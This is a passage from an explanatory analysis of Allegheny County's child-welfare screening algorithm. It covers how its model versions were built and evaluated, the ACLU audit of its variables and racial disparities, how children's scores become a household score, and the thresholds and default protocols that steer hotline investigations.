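Version 2 dropped public benefits and most of the behavioral health variables. Vaithianathan and colleagues attribute this to changes in the data rather than to criticism that the tool punished poverty and illness. The benefits data had changed over time and no longer matched the data used to build the first model. Behavioral health agencies had also changed how they defined and grouped diagnoses, and nobody had the information to convert the old categories into the new ones. The team was already working on a way to bring behavioral health back in more detail. According to the ACLU, Version 3 uses diagnoses again.

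Version 2 still includes measures of poverty without the benefits data. It still uses the poverty rate of the ZIP code, and the new birth records add whether Medicaid paid for the delivery. They also add the mother's age, education and marital status when the child was born, whether she smoked before the pregnancy, and whether she had already had four or more children. The birth record doesn't change if she later stops smoking or finishes school.

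The developers added the allegations partly to make the score more credible to screeners, who had always relied heavily on them. If the teacher in the invented case had called in 2019, her report of a hungry boy who kept missing school could have switched on the variables for neglect and truancy. In 2016, it would not have affected his score. These variables record only the type of allegation, so a child who missed lunch and a child who is starving could both count as "neglect". Some of the other variables, such as whether the call came in before noon, are hard to connect with anything at home.

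The new model is a LASSO regression, which replaces the two t-ratio cut-offs with a penalty. The computer looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

Every weight now adds to the total. If a variable doesn't reduce the prediction error by more than its weight adds, its weight becomes exactly zero and the variable drops out. A larger λ (lambda) leaves fewer variables. The developers started with 451 variables and ended with 126.

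To set λ, the developers split the training data into ten parts, repeatedly fitted the model to nine and tested it on the tenth. By the ACLU's account, they then chose the largest λ whose AUC was within one standard error of the highest, a common rule that gives up a little measured accuracy for a simpler model. This is more systematic than trial and error with t-ratios, but people still chose the rule, the measure of accuracy and the 451 variables.

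### Would another model have flagged other families?

In January 2017, five months after the launch, the developers tried a random forest. This method builds hundreds of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about a case, and combines their answers. It can detect combinations of factors that a regression misses unless someone adds them by hand. For example, a prior referral might matter much more when the child is an infant.

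The random forest appeared to predict removals much better than the regression, with an AUC of 0.881 compared with 0.77. The developers then compared the 25 percent of children that each model rated riskiest. Of the children later removed from home, 54 percent had been flagged by both models, 24 percent by the forest alone, 5 percent by the regression alone, and 17 percent by neither. The developers recommended showing a flag from the forest alongside the regression's score.

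A year later, Chouldechova and colleagues reported two mistakes in how the team had tested the original model. First, the team had split the rows at random between training and test data, so one child in a referral could be in the training data and a sibling in the test data. Because courts often remove siblings together, the model had in effect seen some of the answers. Second, the team had selected the variables using all the data, including the part meant for testing.

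The first mistake can help a forest far more than a regression. Siblings in the same referral share parents, an address and the person accused of harming them. A tree can split the data finely enough to isolate a single household, then predict one sibling's outcome from another's. A regression with 71 weights is much less able to memorize families.

When the team kept siblings together, the forest's AUC was 0.77 and that of the Version 1 copy was 0.74. The corrected test used the same number of investigated child-referrals as the January 2017 exercise, 46,503, so a change in the data is an unlikely reason for the forest's drop from 0.881. Chouldechova and colleagues don't discuss that figure specifically, but the sibling error very probably explains most of it. (The team's accounts differ on one detail. The 2018 paper says that the same child could also appear on both sides of the split,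 while Vaithianathan and colleagues say that only siblings could.)

The figures of 24 and 5 percent are therefore unreliable. They imply that the forest caught about 19 percentage points more of the removed children than the regression did. In the corrected test, with the same 25 percent cut-off, the forest caught 58 percent and the copy caught 54, a difference of four points. The team says that finding the errors earlier would not have changed whether or how the county launched the tool. That may be true, since the county launched it with the regression, but the errors did affect the case for adding a forest.

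Two models with similar accuracy can flag different families. For Version 2, the developers compared the LASSO with a new random forest and with XGBoost, which builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. This time they kept all the children in a referral on the same side of the split between training and test data.

| | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
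| AUC | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Referrals labeled high-risk | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Referrals labeled low-risk | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Referrals with a later removal that the model labeled high-risk | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Black children's share of those flagged as high-risk | 36.8% | 36.1% | 35.2% |

The two models' AUCs are practically the same, but for every 1,000 referrals, XGBoost would label 24 more as high-risk than the LASSO would. At least 24 families would get a different label, and probably more, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such disagreements can be concentrated in particular groups of people.

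Vaithianathan and colleagues chose the LASSO partly because it gave the most similar results by race. Black children whom it flagged were 3.1 times as likely to be removed as Black children whom it did not flag, and the ratio for other children was 3.2. With XGBoost, the ratios were 2.5 and 3.3. The researchers also wanted a model they could maintain, and a tool that draws on so many databases needs to be easy to check. A LASSO is a list of weights, so an analyst can trace a strange score back to a faulty record, which is much harder with a thousand linked trees. Racial balance and ease of maintenance are good reasons for choosing a model, and here they also helped decide which families got a label.

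### What happened when auditors took records away

The county gave the ACLU anonymized training data, the weights of several versions of the tool, and three months of real scores from early 2021. Gerchick and colleagues worked mainly with the slightly updated Version 2 in use in July 2021. They removed certain kinds of record and refitted the model by the county's procedure to see how much accuracy each kind added.

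The auditors were particularly interested in what they call "ever-in" variables, which record whether a person has ever been in a system, such as the county jail or juvenile probation, no matter how long ago. A jail booking counts even if it never led to a conviction. The auditors object that families cannot change these variables. They also found that these records are much more common among Black families. In 65 percent of referrals with at least one Black household member, someone had been in the county jail, compared with 40 percent of other referrals. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27 and 9 percent.

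The full model had an AUC of 0.739, and removing either the juvenile probation variables or the ever-in variables lowered it to 0.737. When the auditors removed both sets and the behavioral health variables, the AUC fell by less than 0.01. But without juvenile probation data, the share of families with a probation record whom the model labeled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent. Removing the ever-in variables also narrowed a racial gap in referrals naming five or more people, where the model had recommended investigation for 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. The difference fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

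To test the behavioral health variable, the auditors looked for people in the county's data who were identical on every variable in the model except whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioral health record. In the several matches they found, those with the record scored between 0 and 3 points higher. The auditors describe this as a penalty for disability, a concern that also drew the attention of the US Justice Department. Because the records cover only public services, the variable may partly measure who paid for the treatment. There were too few matches to establish how often the difference reached three points, but three points would move a household from 15 to 18, which is enough for the strictest label.

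A record can change someone's score by three points even when leaving such records out of the model hardly affects its accuracy, as an invented example with four children shows. Courts later remove Ana and Ben, who score 19 and 13, but not Carl and Dee, who score 15 and 8. The AUC compares each removed child with each child who stayed at home. Ana scores higher than both Carl and Dee, and Ben scores higher than Dee but lower than Carl. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. If a behavioral health record raises Carl's score from 15 to 18, he is still above Ben and below Ana, so the AUC stays at 0.75, but his family now faces a mandatory investigation.

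Errors can also cancel out in a large group. With 100 removed children and 400 others, there are 40,000 pairs to compare. A fall from 0.739 to 0.737 means that, on balance, 80 more pairs are in the wrong order. Thousands of pairs might have switched from the right order to the wrong one, with 80 fewer switching the other way.

The remaining variables can also make up for much of what the auditors took out. A teenager on probation often has earlier referrals too, so a model refitted without probation data can put more weight on the referrals. The matched comparison holds every weight fixed and changes one fact about one person, so it measures how much the record changed a score in the model as it stood. The refitted models show how well the county could have predicted removals without such records.

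*The Misuse of AUC*, a paper from the same year (2023), criticizes practitioners in several fields, including child welfare, for using this measure to defend their choice of model. The criticism applies to the developers, who tuned Version 2 to maximize the AUC. It also limits what the audit can prove, because the AUC covers the whole ranking, including the order of children at 3 and 4, which has no practical effect, while the county acts mainly on the top scores. To measure the effect of dropping the probation records, you would have to count how many children whom courts later removed would fall below a score of 18 without them. The auditors used the AUC because the developers had, and say they don't endorse it. Their results make a good case that the county could have dropped these variables with little loss of accuracy by its own measure, and that keeping them was therefore a policy choice.

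### The case for using more data

The developers' main argument is that screeners were already using these records, but haphazardly. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that before the tool the county expected screeners to review the linked data but gave them little guidance on how to weigh it and had no way to confirm that they had looked at it. Screeners also didn't find out what later happened to the families, so they had little chance to learn which facts mattered.

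Simple rules did worse than the model in the developers' tests. One rule flagged any referral involving someone who had been in at least two others in the past year. It flagged 21 percent of referrals, and courts removed 15 percent of the children in them within two years. Of the children in the same number of referrals with the highest model scores, courts removed 27 percent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the checklists many other agencies use have to be short, depend on subjective answers and are easy to fill in wrongly.

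It supports this with a study from California that compared a predictive model with the state's checklist. Of the 7 percent of children the model ranked riskiest, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the checklist rated riskiest. The researchers had set out to build the model from child protection records alone, without jail, health or benefits data. The result is good evidence for using a model instead of a checklist, but it does little to show that a county needs those other records.

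On consent, the county argued that it already owned the data and that hotline staff could already see them. The ethical reviewers, Dare and Gambrill, broadly agreed, but said the argument's strength depended on whether a diligent screener could have found the same information. They also wanted rules for using the records of people only marginally connected to a call.

The county's argument addresses permission to look at a record better than the effect of scoring it. A screener could overlook or discount a father's old jail booking, but if the model gives the booking a weight, it counts every time. The county wanted that consistency, but it can disadvantage a family with an old record and a trivial complaint against it.

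The county has not answered the audit's specific findings, as far as the published exchanges show. The ACLU asked it for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when the paper came out. The ACLU of Florida writes that the tool's designers did not respond either. When Youth Today, a news outlet, later asked about criticisms of the data, including the ACLU's, a county spokesman did not answer its detailed questions.

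In its 2024 research summary, the county did mention a related objection, that such models should not use demographic factors or ZIP codes. Some participants had raised it in discussion groups that researchers held with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and nonprofit staff. The county wrote that the groups' concerns "did not appear justified", mainly because studies had found that racial gaps narrowed after the tool's introduction. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, make the same argument at greater length. They compare the tool with the staff decisions it was meant to improve. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to have a tool at all, but it does not show whether a version without the juvenile probation records would have narrowed the gaps further.

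## How do the children's scores become one score for the household?

Whatever records go into it, the model makes a prediction about one child at a time, while the hotline makes one decision about the whole family. In Version 2, the software gets from one to the other in four steps:

1. It calculates each child's probability of removal within two years.
2. It converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 by comparing it with predictions for children reported between 2010 and 2014.
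3. It picks the highest score among all the children on the referral.
4. It shows the screener that score, or a label such as "high-risk" in its place.

### From a probability to a rank

The boundaries between the twenty groups of old predictions are fixed cut-offs. A child reported in 2021 scored 20 if her probability was above the cut-off for the top 5 percent of old predictions. The share of children scoring 20 in 2021 could differ from 5 percent, depending on how families and their records had changed.

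It is not entirely clear which children's scores the developers used to set the cut-offs. According to the ACLU, they used the data they had set aside for testing, which covered only children whom staff had investigated. Vaithianathan and colleagues, however, describe a score of 20 as the top 5 percent of "all child-referrals". If the ACLU is right, probably fewer than 5 percent of all reported children would score 20, because investigated children tend to have higher predicted risk than the rest.

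Ranks also hide how far apart two children's predicted risks are. Suppose one group runs from 8 to 9 percent and the top group starts at 40 percent. Children at 8.9 and 9.1 percent get different scores, while children at 41 and 70 percent both get a 20. The ACLU quotes Chouldechova and colleagues calling the choice of twenty groups "not a principled decision". Outcomes varied widely even within the top group. In Version 2's test data, courts removed a child within two years in about 55 percent of referrals where a child scored 20.

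### Why every child counts

In the 2017 report that Allegheny County DHS reprinted, the developers wrote that there was "considerable debate and discussion" about how to present the scores to screeners. They gave two reasons for scoring every child rather than only the alleged victim. Staff have to assess all the children named in a referral anyway, and frontline staff told the developers that the choice of whom to record as the victim was "somewhat arbitrary". If a caller reports that a parent is using drugs or that a family is homeless, every child in the home may be affected, but screeners did not consistently record them all as victims. If the tool had scored only victims, its results would have depended on how each screener filled in the form.

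The victim label no longer determines which children get a score, but it can still change the score they get. Version 2's variables include whether the child is recorded as an alleged victim and whether the referral has exactly one victim.

The screener's list of people matters too. By Allegheny County DHS's account, the tool scores all the children who live in the household or whom the screener adds to the case. An extra child's own score can raise the household's score or leave it unchanged, but it can never lower it. (Adding someone can also change the other children's scores, in either direction, because the model uses information about everyone on the referral.)

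The duty to assess every child explains why each one needs a score, but the ACLU points out that it doesn't determine what the screener should see. In its example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18, and the county has recorded the five-year-old as the alleged victim. The screener could see three different results for the same children, with the same records and predictions. She would see a 5 if the screen showed the alleged victim's score, or an 18 if it showed the highest score. Under the county's current rules, she would see "high-risk" and no number, and the software would set the default to an investigation.

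The "high-risk" label requires a child who scores at least 18 and a child under 16, but they don't have to be the same child. If the eldest were 17 instead of 15, the household would get the label from his score and his little sister's age. The label is the same whether one child scored 18 or all three scored 20. When Version 2 came in, about 28 percent of referrals qualified for a high-risk or low-risk label, so the screener saw no number for them.

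### More children, more chances of a high score

By construction, 15 percent of the child-referrals used to set the scale score 18 or more. If the scores of brothers and sisters were independent of each other, the chance that a household with *n* children had at least one such score would be:

P(at least one score of 18 or more) = 1 − 0.85ⁿ

| Children on the referral | Chance of at least one score of 18 or more, if scores were independent |
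|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 5 | 56% |

The true figures are lower because siblings' records overlap so much. At the other extreme, if siblings always had identical scores, the chance would be 15 percent however many there were. (Both calculations assume that children in large families score much like other children, which may not be true.)

In the developers' test data, which cover families of all sizes, 23.8 percent of referrals qualified for the high-risk label, about 9 percentage points more than the share of children who scored 18 or above. A household's highest score is at least as high as any one child's, so using a single child's score instead could only remove labels. The 9-point difference is a rough estimate of the share of referrals that would lose the label if the county picked one child at random. That share would probably be smaller if the county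 used the alleged victim's score, since some referrals have several victims and victims may score higher than their siblings.

That is about 90 referrals in every 1,000. Replacing the LASSO with XGBoost would have added a net 24 high-risk labels. For the label, the rule for combining the children's scores seems to have mattered at least as much as some of the choices about the model itself. Whether a family was then investigated also depended on the supervisor.

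The same upward shift appeared in the scores that screeners saw under Version 1. The scale divides children into twenty equal groups, so 30 percent should score between 15 and 20. But by the end of 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS, 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of white children had received a score in that range. Some of the increase came from using the higher of two models' scores and the highest score among siblings, and some may have come from changes in which families were reported.

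Errors also tend to raise the highest score. If a model gives children who should score 15 either a 12 or an 18, with equal probability, an only child has a one in two chance of an 18. With three such children whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets an 18 is seven in eight. The real effect is smaller because siblings share many of the same records, and so many of the same errors. But a large family still has more chances for one mistaken record to determine the household's score.

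### What the rule did to the racial gap

When the ACLU's auditors gave each child a separate score, similar percentages of Black and non-Black families received each score, except 1 and 20. When they gave each household its highest score, scores rose for everyone, but more for Black households. The auditors found that the county's protocol would have labeled 33 percent of Black households in the old referrals high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households.

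The researchers counted a household as Black if the data recorded at least one person on the referral as Black, which is how the county measures racial gaps in screening. A household with a white mother and her three white children therefore counts as Black if the referral also names her Black boyfriend. The more people a referral names, the more likely it is to meet this definition, and the more likely one of the children is to have a high score. Part of the racial gap could therefore come from the number of people on the referral.

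The auditors considered this and concluded that household size did not explain the gap, because Black households had higher scores on average than other households of the same size. They measured size by the number of children on the referral because they had no figures for everyone living in the home, so their comparison doesn't rule out an effect from the number of adults. They left the detailed results by size to an "extended analysis", which a web search did not find.

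In referrals with five or more individual records, which can include adults, the gap already described (47.4 percent against 30 percent) is wider in percentage points than the overall gap. But in both cases, Black households were roughly 1.6 times as likely to get the label.

A table in the Version 2 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues gives a figure of 36.8 percent that can be read in two ways. It is more likely the share of Black children whom the tool identified as high-risk, which is how the sentence introducing the table describes it. That would be close to the ACLU's 33 percent for Black households. But the table lists the figure as the share of high-risk children who were Black. Black children made up 44 percent of the data, so on that reading the tool flagged them less often than other children, which would seem to contradict the audit. The report doesn't make clear which reading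 is correct.

The audit's percentages describe what the rule would have recommended, and staff did not always follow it. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the actual gap in screening rates between referrals of Black and white children fell by 3.3 percentage points after the county introduced the tool. The audit did not compare the hotline with and without the tool, so the two findings don't conflict.

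### Accurate about whom?

The developers' main measure of accuracy, an AUC of about 0.76, is based on each child's score and what happened to that child. Screeners never see these scores. Accuracy can differ depending on whether we count children or households, as the ACLU's example family shows if we treat any score of 18 or more as a prediction of removal.

| What the court later does | Counting each child separately | Counting the household once |
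|---|---|---|
| Removes nobody | One false alarm and two correct predictions | A false alarm |
| Removes only the 15-year-old | Three correct predictions | A correct prediction |
| Removes only the 5-year-old | One false alarm, one missed child and one correct prediction | A correct prediction |

Counting by household makes the tool look worse if the court removes nobody, because the two correct predictions are no longer counted. But it makes the tool look better if the court removes only the five-year-old, because her removal counts as a correct prediction for the household even though the high score was her brother's. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger across thousands of families.

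The auditors tested the tool with six combinations of score and outcome. They gave each child her own score, the alleged victim's score, the household's highest score or a protocol label, and they counted either that child's removal or the removal of any child on the referral. The tool often did best when they evaluated it child by child, as the developers had. When they used a household score or label, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false alarms and larger racial differences. A version of the AUC that compares children across racial groups was markedly worse for Black people under all six combinations.

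The ACLU fairly says that the developers "generally" reported results for individuals, but the Version 2 report has some figures for whole referrals. For every 1,000 referrals in the test data, the tool would have labeled 238 high-risk, and courts later removed at least one child in about 113 of those. The other 125 were false alarms by this measure, about 16 percent of all referrals that did not lead to a removal. The tool would have missed another 98 referrals that led to a removal. The text beside the table gives slightly different numbers, with removals in around 43 percent of the flagged referrals rather than 47.6 percent. These figures are more useful to a hotline manager than the AUC because they describe the label that staff see.

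### The case for the highest score

An investigation affects the whole household even if the call was about one child, because the investigator visits the home and talks to relatives and teachers. One child at high risk may be reason enough to investigate. Averaging the children's scores would be hard to defend, because the ACLU's family would then score 11, and a teenager at high risk would get less attention simply because he had two younger siblings who seemed safe. Using only the victim's score would leave out his score altogether.

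The highest score also makes sense mathematically. The chance that a court removes *at least one* child can't be lower than the chance for the child most at risk:

highest child's probability ≤ P(at least one removal) ≤ sum of the children's probabilities

If the three children's probabilities of removal are 4, 8 and 35 percent, the chance that at least one of them is removed is between 35 and 47 percent. It will be near the bottom of that range if courts usually remove siblings together. So if the children's probabilities are right, the highest one doesn't overstate the risk to the household.

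The scale is misleading because an 18 puts a child in the top 15 percent of children, but about 24 percent of households qualified for the high-risk label. The county could have kept the highest-score rule but ranked households against each other, so that an 18 meant the top 15 percent of households. Fewer families would then have reached the threshold.

How many families should be investigated depends partly on how much an investigation harms them. Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) write in *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool’s Overestimation of Utility and Risk* that agencies investigate more than three million US children each year and close most investigations without finding maltreatment. Families describe the experience as frightening and invasive, and children with low scores also go through it when a sibling's high score leads to an investigation.

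The county could also use the highest score to set the default and still show the screener all the scores. Staff elsewhere seem to have worked with separate scores. A case note from a screening team in Colorado, reproduced in *Better Together?* (2025), lists a similar tool's scores for one family as "8, 2 and 1", presumably one for each child. If the caller is worried about a five-year-old and the screen shows 5, 10 and 18, the screener can see that the high score belongs to a different child and ask the caller about him. If the screen shows only "high-risk", she may take it as confirmation that the five-year-old is in danger. The county warned screeners about this kind of confirmation bias in their training.

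## Where was the line for a mandatory investigation drawn?

The model and the highest-score rule produce one score for each household. The developers let Allegheny County decide how high a score should lead to an investigation. According to Hornby Zeller Associates, the department chose 18. If any child on a referral had a removal score of 18 or more, the software marked the referral as a "mandatory screen-in".

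Under Version 1, the software classed all other scored referrals as low (1 to 9), medium (10 to 14) or high (15 to 20), using the higher of the removal and re-referral scores. The mandatory label ignored the re-referral score, so a screener could see a score of 20 without the label and, on the next call, see the label for a family whose highest score was 18.

### A line meant to catch deaths and near-deaths

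According to the developers' 2017 report, which Allegheny County DHS reprinted, the threshold was meant to capture as many Act 33 events as possible. These deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment were the top priority for the county's leaders. The developers sorted 123 past events by the label each referral would have received. The mandatory group contained 60 (49 percent) of the events but made up 24 percent of referrals.

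That aim alone doesn't explain the choice of 18, because a threshold of 1 would have captured every death and near-death by sending an investigator to every family. The leaders must have weighed the deaths against something else, most likely the number of investigations the county could handle, since some staff told Hornby Zeller's evaluators before the launch that they expected the volume to rise. The developers mention only the deaths in their explanation and don't compare 18 with 17 or 19.

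Act 33 events are also so rare that any rule built around them will mostly affect other families. Overall, about one child-referral in a thousand was linked to one. In the mandatory group, the rate was about twice that, or roughly one in 500. Because there were only 123 events, the 49 percent has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

The developers called these deaths and injuries "good proxies for high risk families" and said they had not chosen them for being preventable. They did not claim that the rule would have saved half of these children. They considered that screening could have made a difference only if the death or injury came more than 50 days after the call, which was true of just 18 referrals. If the threshold caught the same share of these 18 as of all the events, about half, it would have flagged about nine referrals over several years, and staff would have investigated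 some of those anyway.

Most of the other events happened before or around the time of the call. A near-death can leave records that raise a child's score, so the 49 percent figure may overstate how well the line identifies families before such an event.

In the tool's first four months, another rule worked against the leaders' aim. The software calculated a score only if it could match a child on the referral to an existing county record. The youngest children are the most likely to die from maltreatment, but newborns often have no record of their own. A newborn with no older siblings on the referral could therefore be left without a score, and so without a mandatory label, even if the parents had a long history with the county. The county soon decided this was too restrictive, and from December 2016 a match for anyone on the referral, child or adult, was enough.

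### What happened to families on each side of the line

The developers also worked out what had happened to past referrals in each group, before the county had a tool.

| Group | Share of referrals | Investigated at the time | Reported again within two years | Removed within two years | Share of Act 33 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 24% | 29.7% | 1.8% | 6% |
| Medium | 28% | 36% | 41.8% | 4.4% | 15% |
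| High | 27% | 49% | 54.8% | 8.9% | 30% |
| Mandatory | 24% | 75% | 46.8% | 22.3% | 49% |
| All | 100% | 47% | 44.4% | 9.7% | 100% |

(The developers' own table prints 60 percent for the low group's share of Act 33 events, but seven events out of 123 is 6 percent.)

The line separated families by the outcome the model predicts, which is removal. Children in the mandatory group were about twelve times as likely to be removed as children in the low group. The mandatory group made up a quarter of referrals but accounted for roughly 57 percent of all later removals, calculated from each group's size and removal rate.

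Nearly 78 of every 100 children in the mandatory group were not removed within two years. Some may have stayed at home because an investigator found a problem and the family got help, and others may never have been in danger. The table doesn't show which children were which, so it would be wrong to count all 78 as mistakes or to assume that an investigation helped them.

The mandatory group was less likely than the high group to be reported again, partly because a high re-referral score could put a family in the high group but not in the mandatory one. Staff had also investigated most of the mandatory group, and investigated children were less likely to be reported again.

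In its 2019 answers to common questions, the department gave much higher figures for the highest-risk children. It wrote that callers reported nine in ten of them again if staff had closed the referral, and that half went into foster care if staff had investigated. These figures look more like those for children with a score of 20, about half of whom went into foster care in some of the later tests. They don't fit the mandatory group as a whole, and they are a poor guide to a typical family with a score of 18.

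### How many investigations could the rule add?

The rule could add an investigation only where staff would otherwise have closed the referral. Of every 1,000 referrals, about 240 fell in the mandatory group, and staff had already been investigating about 180 of those. If supervisors had followed the label every time, and nothing else had changed, they would have investigated another 60:

24% × (100% − 75%) = 6% of all referrals

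The overall screen-in rate would have risen from 47 to 53 percent, which is about 13 percent more investigations. This is the most the label could have added directly. The actual increase may have been smaller, because supervisors could overrule the label and busy staff might have closed other cases to make room for the extra ones. The calculation leaves out scores below 18, which could have changed decisions in either direction.

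The result depends heavily on the 75 percent starting point. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a lower one, 58 percent, in a different sample. If 24 percent of the referrals in that sample also qualified for the label, the rule could add investigations for at most 24% × 42%, or about 10 percent, of all referrals in the sample.

The lower starting point may be more realistic. Once the rule was in force, staff investigated 61 percent of mandatory referrals, and a rule in favor of investigating seems unlikely to have lowered the rate from 75 percent. The 75 percent figure more likely comes from older referrals, because the hotline's screen-in rate was falling before the launch, after a change in state law brought in more calls.

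The county also put the line where staff and the model already agreed most often, so a lower line would have changed many more decisions. If the county had extended the mandatory label to the whole high group, full compliance would have meant investigating another 14 percent of referrals (27% × 51%), because staff were closing about half of the referrals in that group. But the removal rate in that group was 8.9 percent, well under half the rate above the line, so a smaller share of the extra investigations would have reached children whom courts later removed.

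In 2016 the county could also have set a default to close referrals in the low group. Staff had been investigating 24 percent of them, so this default could have prevented investigations in up to 5 percent of all referrals (20% × 24%), nearly as many as the mandatory rule could add. The county didn't introduce such a default for more than two years. Seven of the 123 deaths and near-deaths were in the low group, and leaders whose main concern was those deaths may not have wanted to use software to advise staff to close such calls.

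### What "mandatory" meant

The developers wrote that call screeners would have to accept these referrals for an in-person investigation, but that supervisors could override the requirement at their discretion. The county documented and reviewed every override. In training before the launch, staff learned that the tool "does not mandate the response" to any referral and that they could still screen out referrals with high scores. By 2019 the department was putting the word "mandatory" in quotation marks.

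Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, call the label an "auto screen-in" and explain that it set a default action that nobody was required to follow. (They describe the threshold as "above 18", but Hornby Zeller's account and the county's later rules start at 18.) The most accurate short description is probably from De-Arteaga and colleagues, who describe guidelines that "strongly encourage" staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

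A supervisor could agree with the label without explaining why, but disagreeing meant overriding it and leaving a record for someone else to review. Neither choice was difficult, but a supervisor at the end of a busy shift might notice the difference, especially if a child later came to harm after an override.

Before the launch, one administrator worried that the label would lead to investigations even when the caller's report didn't warrant one. Dare and Gambrill, the ethical reviewers, were more comfortable with the idea. They thought a home visit would let an experienced worker judge whether the family really was at risk. They also noted that a higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms, "though that will carry its own costs". Their point about home visits applies better to removals than to investigations, because a visit can stop a mistaken score from leading to a removal, but the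 family has still had an investigator in their home.

### From one rule to two

Version 2 replaced the mandatory label with a "high-risk protocol" and added a "low-risk protocol". The department dates the low-risk protocol to November 2018, just before the new model went live, and it has changed considerably since.

| | Version 1 (August 2016) | Version 2 (late 2018) | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
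| Default to investigate | Removal score of 18 or more | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 |
| Default to close | None | Score of 10 or less and every child 12 or older | Score of 12 or less and every child 7 or older |

Vaithianathan and colleagues report that in Version 2, the high-risk protocol, which favored investigation, covered 24 percent of referrals, and the low-risk protocol, which favored not investigating, covered 4 percent. The county made no recommendation for the other 72 percent. The 24 percent is almost identical to the figure in the developers' test data, so these shares probably describe old referrals that the team scored afterwards, and the mix of live calls may have been different.

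The two rules treat age differently. One child under 16 is enough for the high-risk protocol, but a single young child rules out the low-risk protocol for the whole household. Both choices favor investigating when there is a young child in the home. (The county's documents disagree slightly about the upper limit. The developers' definition includes children aged 16, while the text on the screen says "under Age 16". A household whose only child is 16 would be on one side of the rule or the other depending on which version the programmers used.)

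The department's 2019 reflections suggest why age came into the high-risk rule. Many of the children in high-scoring referrals that staff declined to investigate were older, and screeners did not feel that the complaints about them described abuse or neglect. The model scored them highly because their families had a long history with child protection and other services. The department believed the risk was real, since hospital records showed more serious injuries among these children, including self-inflicted ones. But it wondered whether child protection was the right place for them and considered directing them to other support. An age limit of 16 addresses only a small part of this concern, because it removes the default of an investigation only for older teenagers with no younger children in the household.

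The county widened the low-risk rule at some point between April 2019 and April 2024. Allegheny County DHS says that changes to these policies in general are made by its leadership, with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis. It doesn't explain why it chose a score of 12 or an age of 7. The change fits one of the tool's stated aims, to reduce intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely.

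For the same scores, the new rule must cover more families than the old one, because every family that met the old conditions also meets the new ones. How many more is unclear, since neither the department's 2024 description of the rules nor its public page in October 2026 gives a newer figure for the share covered by either protocol.

The new limit also broadens the meaning of "low risk". A child with a 12 has a higher predicted risk than at least 55 percent of the children used to set the scale, and would have counted as medium risk under Version 1. The county could reply that removal is uncommon even in the middle of the scale, and the 4.4 percent rate in Version 1's medium group supports that, although the models differ and a 12 in 2024 may not mean the same risk as a 12 in 2016. But a supervisor who takes "low-risk" to mean that the family is near the bottom of the scale could be badly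 wrong.

Suppose the invented six-year-old and his fourteen-year-old sister had a household score of 12. In 2019 the screener would have seen the number with no recommendation. In April 2024 she would still have seen the number, because the boy was under seven. If the teacher had made the same report a few months later, after his seventh birthday, and the score was still 12, the screen would have shown "low-risk" and the software would have set the default decision to screen out.

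### A label in place of a number

When the screen shows a 14, the screener can weigh the score against what the caller said or ignore it, and the software doesn't suggest a decision. But under either protocol, the software preselects a decision, and a supervisor has to change it if staff disagree. Under Version 2, a supervisor who wanted to close a high-risk referral had to justify doing so in writing.

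Under the protocols, supervisors also don't see the score itself, so a supervisor can't tell a family that scored 18 from one that scored 20. The difference could help her decide which default to override, since removals in Version 2's test data were more common at 20 than at 18 and 19. More information is lost at the low end, where the 2024 label covers every score from 1 to 12.

Accounts differ on whether Version 1 also hid the score for mandatory referrals. The developers wrote in 2017 that screeners saw a category and a score, with an extra alert for mandatory referrals. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince wrote in 2019 that the screen showed either the mandatory label or the score. If the 2019 account is right, a supervisor overriding the label in 2017 also could not see how far above the line the family had scored.

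Research on caseworkers suggests that a plain number in the middle of the scale may have little effect. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones, but even then they seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool relied too much on a family's history and had too little information about its circumstances. If staff in Allegheny County react the same way, the county's labels mostly cover scores that would have caught their attention anyway.

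In 2019 the county said the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", though the low-risk protocol was then only a few months old. It called the defaults "nudges" and said it had chosen them out of concern that the score would otherwise have too much power. The department was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores.

Later evidence suggests a somewhat larger effect at the top of the scale. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before the county had any tool. The chance that staff would investigate a GPS report rose by about 2 percentage points, and the vast majority of the increase came from children under the high-risk protocol. That increase is well below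 the 6 percent ceiling for Version 1, although the model and period differ.

The increase can't be attributed to the default alone, because the score, the label and other policy changes were all introduced between the two periods, and the later period includes the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Comparing families who scored 17 with those who scored 18 would come closer to isolating the protocol's effect, because their predicted risks are similar but only those who scored 18 can get the high-risk label.

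## What did screeners do when the tool showed a wrong score?

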